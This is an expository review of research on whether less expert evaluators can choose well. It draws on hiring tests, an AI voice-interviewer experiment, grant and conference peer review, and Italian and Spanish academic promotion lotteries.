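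When managers overruled the test, they chose worse, on balance, than if they had followed it, though some exceptions may have been right and the managers may still have known something useful. They may have been prejudiced or made honest misjudgements, and the data can't separate the two. They probably weren't afraid of being outshone, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

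The study didn't measure whether the managers could do the job themselves, so it can't show whether more knowledgeable managers made better exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The test's makers could also learn from large numbers of people who had done nearly identical work, which a committee appointing a head of research will never be able to do.

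### An interviewer that has never done the job

A structured interview ought to work even when the interviewer has no experience of the job. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested something close to this at a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the company randomly assigned 67,056 of 70,884 applications. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI voice agent, and others could choose. The comparison between the first two groups covers 53,660 applications.

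The AI agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which had required questions but allowed follow-ups. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made the decision. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a survey in which about 60% of the company's recruiters expected the AI-led interviews to be of lower quality.

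Applicants received an offer in 9.73% of cases after an AI interview and 8.70% after a human one, an increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Much of this follows from the larger number of offers, but even among people who had accepted one, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. The two groups therefore seem to have left at about the same rate once they had begun. If recruiters had merely become more lenient, the extra hires should have done worse. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

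The AI interviews covered more topics on average, but only 42% of them met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of the human ones. In the later version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the benefit mainly to consistency. When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the difference between two applicants' interviews comes from the recruiters, and using a single AI agent removes much of that variation. However, 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems.

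In the experiment, the recruiter who evaluated a human-led interview had always conducted it too. Having an AI conduct the interview therefore also separated interviewing from evaluating. Some of the improvement may come from that separation, in which case having one recruiter interview and another evaluate might have produced that part too.

The result is encouraging but narrow evidence about expertise. An AI interviewer with no working experience of customer service gathered information at least as useful as professional recruiters did, but people wrote its interview guide and judged the answers. The AI also wasn't as ignorant of the work as a hospital administrator is of surgery, since language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which surely includes plenty about customer service. Jabarian says in the Chicago Booth article that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured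 roles best.

### The supervisor's opinion

The validities in the table mostly measure how well a method predicts a supervisor's later opinion of the employee. Supervisors often disagree. According to an analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite, two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate about 0.61 on average in non-managerial jobs and 0.46 in managerial ones. When Sackett and colleagues applied the lower figure to assessment centres, which mainly select managers, the estimated validity rose from 0.29 to 0.33. It rose because the formula corrects more for noisier ratings, not because the method had improved.

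That formula corrects only for random disagreement between supervisors, not for errors they all share. If interviewers and supervisors are both impressed by confident speakers, interview scores will predict ratings well even in jobs where confident speech contributes nothing. The risk is greatest when the supervisor can't judge the work directly. A validity of 0.42 could then partly reflect a non-expert interviewer and a non-expert supervisor making the same mistake.

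In their reply to critics, Sackett and colleagues accept that supervisors' ratings may leave out important parts of performance, but note that such ratings dominate the research on nearly every method, including the studies behind the 1998 summary. The choice of outcome can change how the methods rank. Two of those critics, Cucina and Hayes, mention that cognitive ability predicts how well people shoot a handgun better than it predicts their supervisors' overall ratings. Hough and Oswald (2023) argue in *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* that a test should match the specific outcome the employer cares about. A hospital that wants technically excellent surgeons should therefore be wary of a ranking of methods based on overall impressions of employees in other jobs.

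Some studies avoid ratings. Hoffman and colleagues, and Jabarian and Henkel, measured how long people stayed in the job. This needs no expert judgement, but it is mostly relevant to jobs where leaving early is the main problem. In the 1980s, the US Army's Project A had soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer marked on a checklist whether they did each step correctly. The observer doesn't need to be as good at repairing radios as the best soldier. However, the test measures what people can do at their best, which may differ from what they do on an ordinary day.

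Somebody still has to know which steps belong on the checklist. Call centres and army workshops rarely have this problem, because they already employ people who do the job well and managers who broadly understand it. A hospital appointing its first heart surgeon has nobody who could write the questions or the anchors, so it would have to borrow them from a hospital that already has a heart surgeon.

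## Do grant panels and journal reviewers pick the best research?

Research funders routinely ask active scientists to judge other scientists' proposals, and journals do the same with papers, so the expertise gap in peer review is usually narrow. A reviewer may know less than the applicant about a particular protein, but she knows what a good experiment looks like. If the main problem with hiring committees were that they don't understand the candidates' work, peer reviewers should choose very well.

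### Reviewers who can't agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of biomedical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

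Discussion made grant reviewers agree more with their own panel, but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

However, these applications were all fairly good. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that NIH had eventually funded them all, some straight away and the others after revision. This is range restriction again, and it would lower agreement even among excellent reviewers. The experiment is evidence that reviewers can't tell good proposals from very good ones, but it didn't test whether they can spot bad ones.

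An experiment with many more reviewers had the same limitation. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used scores from 412 scientists on 48 NIH proposals. About 26 scientists scored each proposal, whereas NIH normally uses about three. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, which limits validity to about 0.45, and that a reliability of 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because they were counting publications and past grants, which would produce agreement whether or not the counts are useful.

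Figures from ordinary funding rounds are slightly better. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the average of the three to five reviews an application typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Most of the disagreement arose because a particular reviewer liked or disliked a particular application. Removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

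*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research fellowships, found very high agreement among reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. But if nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close together even if they disagree about the order. In the Norwegian data, the funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together also had the lowest reliability.

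### The same papers, two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured the luck in its decisions by having two committees judge the same papers. (Conference papers matter as much in that field as journal articles do in most others.) In 2014, the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to both committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. In 2021, different organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random.

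In both years, each committee would have rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed much more about rejections. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had an 85% chance of rejection by the other. This difference is mostly because each committee rejected about 77% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 77% of rejections and only 23% of acceptances. For both acceptances and rejections, the real committees got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so the difference gives little support to Dunning's remark that people agree about the worst performers and disagree about the best.

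Agreement was worse at the very top. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, although the committees also considered whether these papers would interest a broad audience.

The organisers showed area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, how the other committee had reached the opposite decision on a paper. The area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee had been right in 7%.

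Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

**score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper**

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed leniency, about half of the remaining variance was therefore one person's opinion, which would include differences in taste and in what people happen to notice. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the 2021 reviews that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large number of reviewers would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee's reviews. A language model judged that 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against the papers were clearly refuted by them, but it used the final versions, in which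 some authors may have fixed a fault that the reviewer had correctly found.

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed from 2017 to 2025. The estimate is 20 to 25%, with no clear trend. It's probably a little low, because the same method underestimated disagreement when Huang tried it on NeurIPS 2021.

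More expertise might not have helped much. The 2021 organisers also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed on how to order their joint papers about a third of the time, even though nobody knows a paper better than the people who wrote it. So some of the disagreement we might blame on a committee's ignorance would presumably remain if the committee knew everything the candidates know.

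### Do good scores lead to good research?

Reviewers who agree may still choose badly, so checking their choices requires following the research afterwards. Danielle Li and Leila Agha did this for 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, in a 2015 paper that Science in the Classroom reproduces with explanatory notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* They wanted to know how much the panels' scores added beyond the applicants' reputations, since a panel that rewarded famous applicants could predict success without reading any proposals.

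Among grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, those that scored one standard deviation worse led to 19.6% fewer citations. Controlling for the applicant's past publications and citations reduced the difference to 15.2%. Adding degrees, experience, previous grants, institution, gender and ethnicity reduced it only slightly further, to 14.8%. About three quarters of the association between scores and citations therefore remained after accounting for the applicant's record and background.

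| Outcome of the grant | Reduction when the score is one standard deviation worse, after all controls |
|---|---|
| Publications | 7% |
| Citations | 15% |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 16% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 19% |
| Papers among the most cited 0.1% | 22% |
| Patents building on the research | 14% |

Panels were best at predicting the rarest successes, which counts against the complaint that they only reward safe projects. Differences in panels' scores also mattered most among the best-rated grants.

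NIH occasionally funds applications ahead of others with better review scores. About 1% of the grants had scores in the worse half of all applications, and these did better than their scores suggested. In contrast, the hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study got worse results when they overruled a test. But they overruled it often, whereas NIH officials made very few exceptions, typically because new results had strengthened the application.

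*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* accepts that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. But it argues that their scores are a poor guide to which of the top applications are better, and a funder with little money has to choose among those.

Both sides can be right, because a reliable average difference can be tiny compared with the variation between individual grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 43 citations, so the correlation between scores and citations, after controls, is roughly 43/574, or 0.07. This estimate is crude, since some of the variation comes from differences between fields and years. A correlation of 0.07 is unmistakable across 137,000 grants but close to useless for choosing between two.

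But these are only the funded grants, whose scores cover a narrow range. NIH scores are percentiles, so across all applications they spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29, compared with about 10 among funded grants. Correcting for this restricted range raises the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.2. The correction assumes the scores predict equally well across the whole range, which may be too generous, because they predicted best near the top. Still, 0.2 is a better guide to what the panels contribute than the figure for funded grants alone.

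In a rare study that included rejected papers, Cortes and Lawrence compared NeurIPS reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

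Range restriction also explains some of this. If the conference simply accepted the top quarter of papers by score, and scores followed a bell curve, the scores would be about 1.5 times as spread out among rejected papers as among accepted ones. An overall validity of 0.3 would then produce correlations of about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may well be worse at ranking good papers, but the difference is probably smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

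For these reasons, some researchers would rather draw lots among the sound proposals. Review with a validity of even 0.2 still picks better proposals on average than a lottery, but the improvement may not justify the reviewers' time.

### Does it help to work in the same field?

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) tested whether reviewers who know an applicant's area choose better. These reviewers should understand the proposal best, but they may also want to win money for their own area or keep it from a competitor.

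Li's model shows how to separate knowledge from favouritism. Suppose that a panel could get research of value *U* by spending its money elsewhere. A reviewer with no stake in the application recommends it if she expects its quality to exceed *U*. A reviewer from the applicant's own area also gets a private benefit *B* from seeing it funded, so he recommends it if

**expected quality > U − B**

The reviewer is too lenient, but he also judges quality more accurately. If his bias, *B*, is large enough, the panel should ignore him altogether. Otherwise, his bias raises the chance of funding for good and bad applications alike, which lifts the line on a graph of that chance against quality. His expertise makes the line steeper by raising the chance for good applications and lowering it for bad ones.

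*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft, explains how Li measured this with nearly 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so applicants with many related reviewers may simply be better. Li therefore used the fact that NIH panels have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, one applicant might have two related permanent members, and another might have one permanent and one temporary. If such applicants are equally good on average,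 any difference in their chances comes from having a more influential reviewer in their area.

Li also needed to know the quality of applications that NIH had rejected. This is usually impossible, but applicants for these grants often propose work they have nearly finished, and they publish it even if they don't get the grant. She matched application titles to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the papers' citations.

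Related reviewers were both better informed and more biased. In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same increase as from a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. But panels with related members also distinguished better between strong and weak applications. In the published version, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding closely related reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The draft estimated the loss from ignoring relatedness at 2 to 3%.

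This is good evidence that knowing the field helps reviewers choose, because Li could see what happened to the rejected applications and didn't rely on the reviewers' own opinion of their expertise. The improvement is small, but the alternative to a related reviewer was another biomedical scientist with a similar record. The 3% is therefore only the difference between a reviewer from the applicant's own area and one from a neighbouring area. A panel of non-scientists would presumably do much worse. Still, the result is encouraging for committees that are only slightly less expert than their candidates.

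Li's comparison also concerns how close a reviewer's work is to the applicant's. It does not show whether more accomplished reviewers choose better, a question economists have studied in Italian promotion committees.

### Why closer experts can be harsher

Two other studies seem to contradict Li, because they found that reviewers are harder on work close to their own. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise and to highly novel proposals.

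Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, examined 1,450 real evaluations of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated themselves as more expert tended to be harsher, although this depended on how senior the reviewer and applicant were.

Part of the explanation may be that these studies define "close" differently. Li's related reviewers had cited the applicant, so they had already found the applicant's work worth using. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal's content was from the evaluator's knowledge, so their close evaluators would include people who know a topic thoroughly but think everyone else working on it is wrong.

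The setting may also matter. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and sit on panels that rank them against people from other areas, so supporting an applicant from their own field can bring it money and attention. Evaluators in a blinded competition have less reason to favor their own field. But the reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' study knew whose applications they were reading, and the more expert ones were still harsher, so anonymity can't fully explain the difference.

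More importantly, a harsh reviewer can be accurate. An expert should find more faults than a novice, as the instructors did in Dunning's nursing example, but if she marks every application down by the same amount, her ranking doesn't change. Li measured whether reviewers' support followed the later quality of the research, whereas the other two studies compared how high the scores were. An expert could be stricter about methods, partial to people she cites and better at telling which project will succeed, all at the same time.

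Specialists' harsher scoring causes problems when panels compare scores from different reviewers. An application sent to two specialists may lose to a worse one sent to two generalists.

Experts don't seem to agree with each other any more than other reviewers do. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would disagree less than ordinary panel members, and found that they disagreed about 15% more. Gallo and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top ones, and the pair's expertise made no difference. (The gap between good and poor applications again partly reflects how few were good enough to fund.)

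Experts are better informed than other reviewers but don't agree with each other more, perhaps because less expert reviewers agree for poor reasons. Two generalists who can't follow a proposal may both rely on the applicant's publication list, while two specialists may read the methods and worry about different steps. A funder that dropped reviewers for disagreeing with their colleagues might therefore lose some of its best reviewers.

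The penalty for novelty is more worrying than harshness. Even a panel of specialists won't know much about a novel proposal, so they have to judge work outside their expertise. Reviewers may mark it down because novel projects fail more often, which is a good reason, or because they can't see why it would work. The scores alone don't show which. Li and Agha found that panels were best at predicting the most cited papers, which suggests that reviewers don't reject every bold idea, but a highly cited paper doesn't necessarily come from a novel proposal.

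### Are citations a fair test?

Nearly all the evidence on whether panels and reviewers choose well relies on citations. Their big advantage over the supervisors' ratings used in hiring research is that they reflect later judgements by hundreds of people, most of whom weren't on the panel. They also allow comparisons across thousands of projects, which no single expert could evaluate.

Reviewers' scores could predict citations without identifying good work if reviewers and citing scientists both favour famous people. Li and Agha address much of this problem by controlling for past publications, experience and institution. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, examined the same problem at four leading economics journals. Among papers that referees had rated equally, those by prolific authors later got more citations. Either the referees had set a higher bar for these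 authors or other economists were citing them too much. Card and DellaVigna then asked specialists to compare matched pairs of papers and judge how many citations each should have relative to the other. They found no sign that the prolific authors had too many.

They conclude that referees and editors seem to want to support less prolific authors. A referee who deliberately gives a newcomer a chance will look worse at predicting citations, even if she judges the quality of papers perfectly. The main score from NeurIPS reviewers is also an imperfect test of how well they predict citations, because it rated quality and the conference asked about impact separately. Among accepted papers, the impact score correlated 0.16 with citations, compared with 0.05 for the quality score. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation than either, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect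 that people are more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite.

Citations can also reflect the panel's mistakes, because the scientists who review proposals in a field belong to the same community as those who later cite the results. If they all overrate a fashionable method, the panel's scores will look valid. Li and Agha's patent results partly address this problem, because most of the patents belonged to private firms, which have their own reasons for using a discovery. Still, neither citations nor patents directly measure improvements in health, which are NIH's purpose. Li and Agha say they would ideally have linked the grants to people's health and survival.

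Citation counts can't include research that was never done. Li could trace rejected applications because much of the work was nearly done, but a scientist with an unusual idea and no preliminary results may drop the idea if the panel rejects it.

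## Do more accomplished professors choose better professors?

Since 2012, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor at an Italian public university has first had to qualify nationally. A public lottery decides which professors judge each field, so chance determines whether candidates face a committee of leading researchers or a less distinguished one. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, used this lottery as something close to an experiment to test whether professors with better research records choose better professors.

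Each of the 184 academic fields has a committee of five full professors, drawn from volunteers with enough recent publications or citations for their field. On average, 26 professors per field are in the draw. The committee reads each candidate's CV and up to ten publications, every member writes a report, and a candidate needs four of the five votes. In the first round, in 2012, candidates applied before the draw, so they couldn't choose a committee that suited them. Applicants withdrew about 10,000 of the 69,000 applications. Committees assessed the rest and approved 37% of the original 69,000. Makany and Zinovyeva then followed the candidates' publications, citations and careers for ten years.

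They rated evaluators by how many articles they had published in high-impact journals over the previous ten years, compared with the other professors in the same draw. They left out the foreign members, who filled the fifth seat in most fields that year. Their results show the effect of replacing one average member with someone whose record is one standard deviation stronger.

With the stronger member, the share of candidates who qualified fell by 1.5 percentage points. Candidates' number of publications counted for about 5% less, and the share of those publications in high-impact journals counted for about 9% more. Stronger evaluators don't seem to have done this by checking the metrics, because their reports were slightly less likely to mention citation counts or top journals. But the shift towards impact depends on what else the analysis includes. Adding half a dozen other features of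 candidates' records, including a second measure of journal impact, turns the estimate for the original measure slightly negative.

### Stricter, or better at ranking?

A committee that passes fewer people will usually pass better ones, even if its members are no better at judging. Makany and Zinovyeva accounted for this by also looking at the rejected candidates.

| Committee | Candidates who qualify | Average quality, qualified | Average quality, rejected |
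|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 9, 8, 6, 4 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Stricter, same ranking | 10, 9, 8, 6 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Same pass rate, better ranking | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

A stricter committee raises the average both among candidates who qualify and among those who don't, because it rejects people who would otherwise have barely qualified. A committee that ranks candidates better raises the average among those who qualify and lowers it among those who don't.

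The Italian data are consistent with stronger committees ranking candidates better. With one stronger member on the committee, the later citations of qualified candidates were 0.011 standard deviations higher and those of rejected candidates were 0.005 lower. This widened the gap between the two groups, which was about 0.24 standard deviations, by roughly 7%. Among people who qualified as associate professors, the share who became full professors within ten years rose by about 1 percentage point from 17%, with no comparable rise among those rejected. These estimates control for each candidate's publications, citations, university and rank at the time, so the stronger committees were noticing something that the public record didn't show.

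Committees that had drawn weaker members than expected passed more people. To equalize pass rates in another check, Makany and Zinovyeva kept only the candidates whom those committees had passed unanimously. That left 33.8% of those committees' candidates, compared with 34.1% passed by committees that had drawn stronger members than expected. The stronger committees' choices were still 2.7 percentage points more likely to become full professors. They also had slightly more citations, although the citation difference was only marginally significant after controls.

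The citations are better evidence than the promotions, because qualifying is itself a step towards promotion. To estimate the effect of qualifying itself, Makany and Zinovyeva used the fact that the lottery also determined whether a candidate's co-author or colleague was on the committee. Qualifying raised the chance of becoming an associate professor within five years by 47 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on later citations, though that estimate is very imprecise.

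### How much difference does it make?

The improvement is real but small. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for hiring committees, when 37% of candidates pass, a committee's validity is about 0.62 times the gap between those who pass and those who fail. A gap of 0.24 therefore means a validity of about 0.15, and one stronger member raises it to about 0.16. Replacing all four Italy-based members with stronger ones would raise it to about 0.19, and the chance of picking the better of two candidates from 55% to 56%. These figures are rough because a few scientists collect a very large share of citations, so the distribution is far from a bell curve. In the career results, a typical committee qualified about 95 applicants for associate professor, so one stronger member would mean about one more future full professor among them.

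But hardly any evaluators in this experiment were judging people far above them, and in most cases the evaluator was probably more accomplished than the candidate. Every evaluator was a full professor who had passed a publication threshold, while most candidates were assistant or associate professors. In the same databases, potential evaluators averaged 60 publications over ten years and candidates averaged 28.

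This makes it more interesting that extra expertise still helped. Judging professors is evidently less orderly than marking a test whose questions run from easy to hard, where a marker would rank everyone below her own level correctly and gain nothing by knowing more. Makany and Zinovyeva suggest that the benefit could be larger where evaluators come from a less select group. That is plausible, but we can't tell from their data what happens when a committee knows much less than its candidates.

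Citations may also exaggerate how well widely published evaluators choose, as they may for grant panels, if the evaluators share the tastes of the scientists who later cite the candidates. Makany and Zinovyeva tested a cruder version of this worry, that evaluators favour people with records like their own. Even when they measured evaluators by total publications, the stronger committees gave less weight to the quantity of a candidate's publications, whereas evaluators who favoured records like their own should have given it more.

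The candidates whom stronger committees qualified also didn't publish significantly more in high-impact journals afterward, controlling for their earlier records. If evaluators had just been picking people with a knack for the journals they published in, there should have been such an increase. However, these candidates didn't publish significantly more in total either. They did better only in citations and careers, and a shared taste for fashionable topics could explain part of that. It would help to have specialists compare the candidates' later work directly, as Card and DellaVigna's specialists did with economics papers.

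### One strong colleague

Stronger evaluators also influenced their colleagues' votes. An evaluator whose record was one standard deviation stronger was 2.3 percentage points less likely to vote for a candidate, and serving with one colleague who was that much stronger made an evaluator 1.8 points less likely to do so. Within a committee, better-published members were no harsher than the others on the same candidate, and 86% of all decisions were unanimous. So stronger members mostly made the whole committee harsher rather than outvoting their colleagues.

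Their colleagues' reports also became longer and used rarer words, by 6 to 7% of a standard deviation. Makany and Zinovyeva treat this as a sign of effort, and it probably is, because evaluators also wrote more about borderline candidates. Evaluators may work harder when someone they admire will read their reports.

The first top researcher on a committee may make the most difference. Makany and Zinovyeva count an evaluator as a top researcher if he or she ranks in the top quarter of Italian full professors in the field. Committees with one top researcher passed 4.2 percentage points fewer candidates than committees with none, those with two passed 7.3 points fewer, and those with three or more 8.6 points fewer. Evaluators with one top researcher among their colleagues wrote reports 30% of a standard deviation longer than evaluators with none, and having three or more made no further difference.

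These findings concern how strict committees were and how much effort they made, not how well they chose. The estimates for candidates' later success are too imprecise to show whether the first top researcher on a committee makes the most difference, and the career estimates suggest, if anything, that the first doesn't. After controls, candidates who qualified were 2.4 percentage points more likely to become full professors if their committee had one top researcher, 3.3 points with two and 6.4 with three. A ministry could reasonably guess that it should spread its best researchers across as many committees as possible, but these figures don't support that.

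Putting more accomplished researchers on committees would also take up their time. Evaluators suggested in informal conversations that the job takes 200 to 300 hours over two years, and a committee assesses about 270 candidates on average. Because the lottery decided who served, Makany and Zinovyeva could compare evaluators with other volunteers who had the same chance of being picked. Serving reduced an average evaluator's output by about 1.5 publications over the next three years. Among researchers with teams of average size, the reduction was about 2.2 publications for top researchers and about 0.6 for the others. Output fell mainly in the social sciences and humanities, where people work alone or in small teams and have nobody to take over when they are busy.

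Most of the missing work would have appeared in lower-impact outlets, which reduces the loss somewhat. But evaluators also supervised about 0.4 fewer doctoral graduates in the long run. Their willingness to volunteer again fell by 1.4 percentage points for an average researcher and 2.6 for one whose record was a standard deviation stronger, so a system that relies on its most accomplished evaluators may gradually lose them.

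### Articles in fake journals

*A Walk on the Wild Side* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) gives a good idea of what weaker evaluators get wrong. It examined how the same Italian committees treated articles in "predatory" journals, which charge authors a fee, claim to offer peer review and publish almost anything. This new kind of journal had spread in the years before the 2012 round, and about 5% of the candidates had an article in at least one journal on a blacklist kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall.

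On average, candidates with a predatory article were 3.5 percentage points less likely to qualify than others with similar CVs. This penalty was about 7 percentage points larger when evaluators' research records were one standard deviation stronger. When evaluators had weak records, a predatory article could improve a candidate's chances.

The blacklist wasn't perfect, so some of these articles were probably sound. To find out how bad the journals were, Bagues and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 of the authors, and just over half replied. For at least 36% of the journals, one or more authors reported malpractice, such as getting no referee reports. Of the 599 blacklisted journals in which the candidates had published, 131 also appeared in Scopus, a citation index that many institutions treat as a guarantee of quality.

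The case shows one way a chooser's knowledge helps. Anyone can count articles, but a good economist knows which journals in her field are worthless, or can tell by reading the article. Someone who has rarely published in serious journals has to trust the journal's name.

### Friends on the committee

A knowledgeable evaluator may also be a friend of the candidate. In the first Italian round, about 15% of candidates had a co-author or a colleague from their own university on the committee. *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2019) found that candidates with a connection were 4.5 percentage points, or 13%, more likely to qualify than comparable candidates without one. They also got more favorable reports from their connection than from the other members.

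Connected candidates were 3 percentage points less likely to go through with their application. Mostly the weak ones withdrew, probably because they had a better idea of their chances, which somebody may have told them. They had reason to withdraw, since a rejected candidate had to wait two years to try again. The connected candidates who stayed in were therefore stronger than they looked, and a study that ignored the withdrawals would have overstated the benefit of a connection by 29%.

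These results don't settle whether the connected evaluators were better informed or just loyal. A study by Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), summarised in *Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates?* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2017), comes closer. It used a similar lottery in Spanish promotions from 2002 to 2006 and found that candidates were 50% more likely to be promoted when the committee included their doctoral supervisor, a co-author or a colleague. Judging by the candidates' publications over the next five years, favouritism outweighed any better information these evaluators had.

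Li found that expertise slightly outweighed bias at NIH. The Spanish results may differ because the ties were closer. Li's related reviewers had only cited the applicant, whereas the Spanish evaluators had trained, written with or worked beside the candidate. The best evaluators seem to be those who know the field well and the candidate hardly at all, but finding them may be impossible in a small field.

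Italy had tried to limit the influence of these friendships before 2012. At first, universities ran their own competitions, in which the hiring department appointed one member of the committee and professors in the field elected the other four. This made it easy to agree on the winner in advance. From 2008, the professors elected twelve people and the ministry drew four of them by lot. Checchi and colleagues compared 664 competitions held at four large universities before and after the change.

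In the sciences and other fields that rely on citation counts, a candidate for associate professor who came from the same university as an outside committee member had a 19-point advantage before the reform and a 4-point one after it. The advantage for candidates from the hiring department fell from 35 points to 22.

Stopping evaluators from helping their friends didn't clearly make the committees better at choosing. Checchi and colleagues measured candidates by their h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. They collected it in 2014, so it included years of later work, and a committee with good foresight should have done well on this measure. For associate professors in those same fields, an h-index one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by about 5 points before the reform and 4 after. For full professors the increase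 grew from 3 points to 7, but outside the citation-based fields there was no improvement.

A lottery also makes committees more average, because it stops bad departments from packing them with cronies and good departments from assembling the best judges they can find. *Peer review research assessment* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2025) found that nearly half the reviewers in Italy's 2020–24 assessment of its universities' research ranked in the national top 30% for citation impact, but a notable minority fell below the median. Reviewers the evaluation agency appointed directly generally had better records than those drawn by lot. The 2012 qualification system is a compromise, since it holds a lottery only among professors above a threshold.

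### Tenure and outside letters

American universities decide whether to give a professor tenure, a permanent post, through department, college and university-wide committees. A historian on the university-wide committee may have to vote on a chemist, so universities ask specialists elsewhere for letters about the candidate's research. UT Austin's *G.10 Letters from External Reviewers* requires at least five, covering the candidate's contributions, trajectory and standing in the field.

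In *Promotion Letters*, Weyland gives the reasons for consulting specialists about a candidate. CVs and citation counts are imperfect guides, especially for assistant professors who haven't been publishing long, and a specialist can judge how original the work is and whether the next projects look promising. The Italian results partly support this, since the stronger evaluators there did notice something about candidates that their records didn't show.

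In *External Reviews in Tenure and Promotions Decisions*, committees of the American Political Science Association noted how little anyone knew about whether external letters improve decisions enough to justify the time they take.

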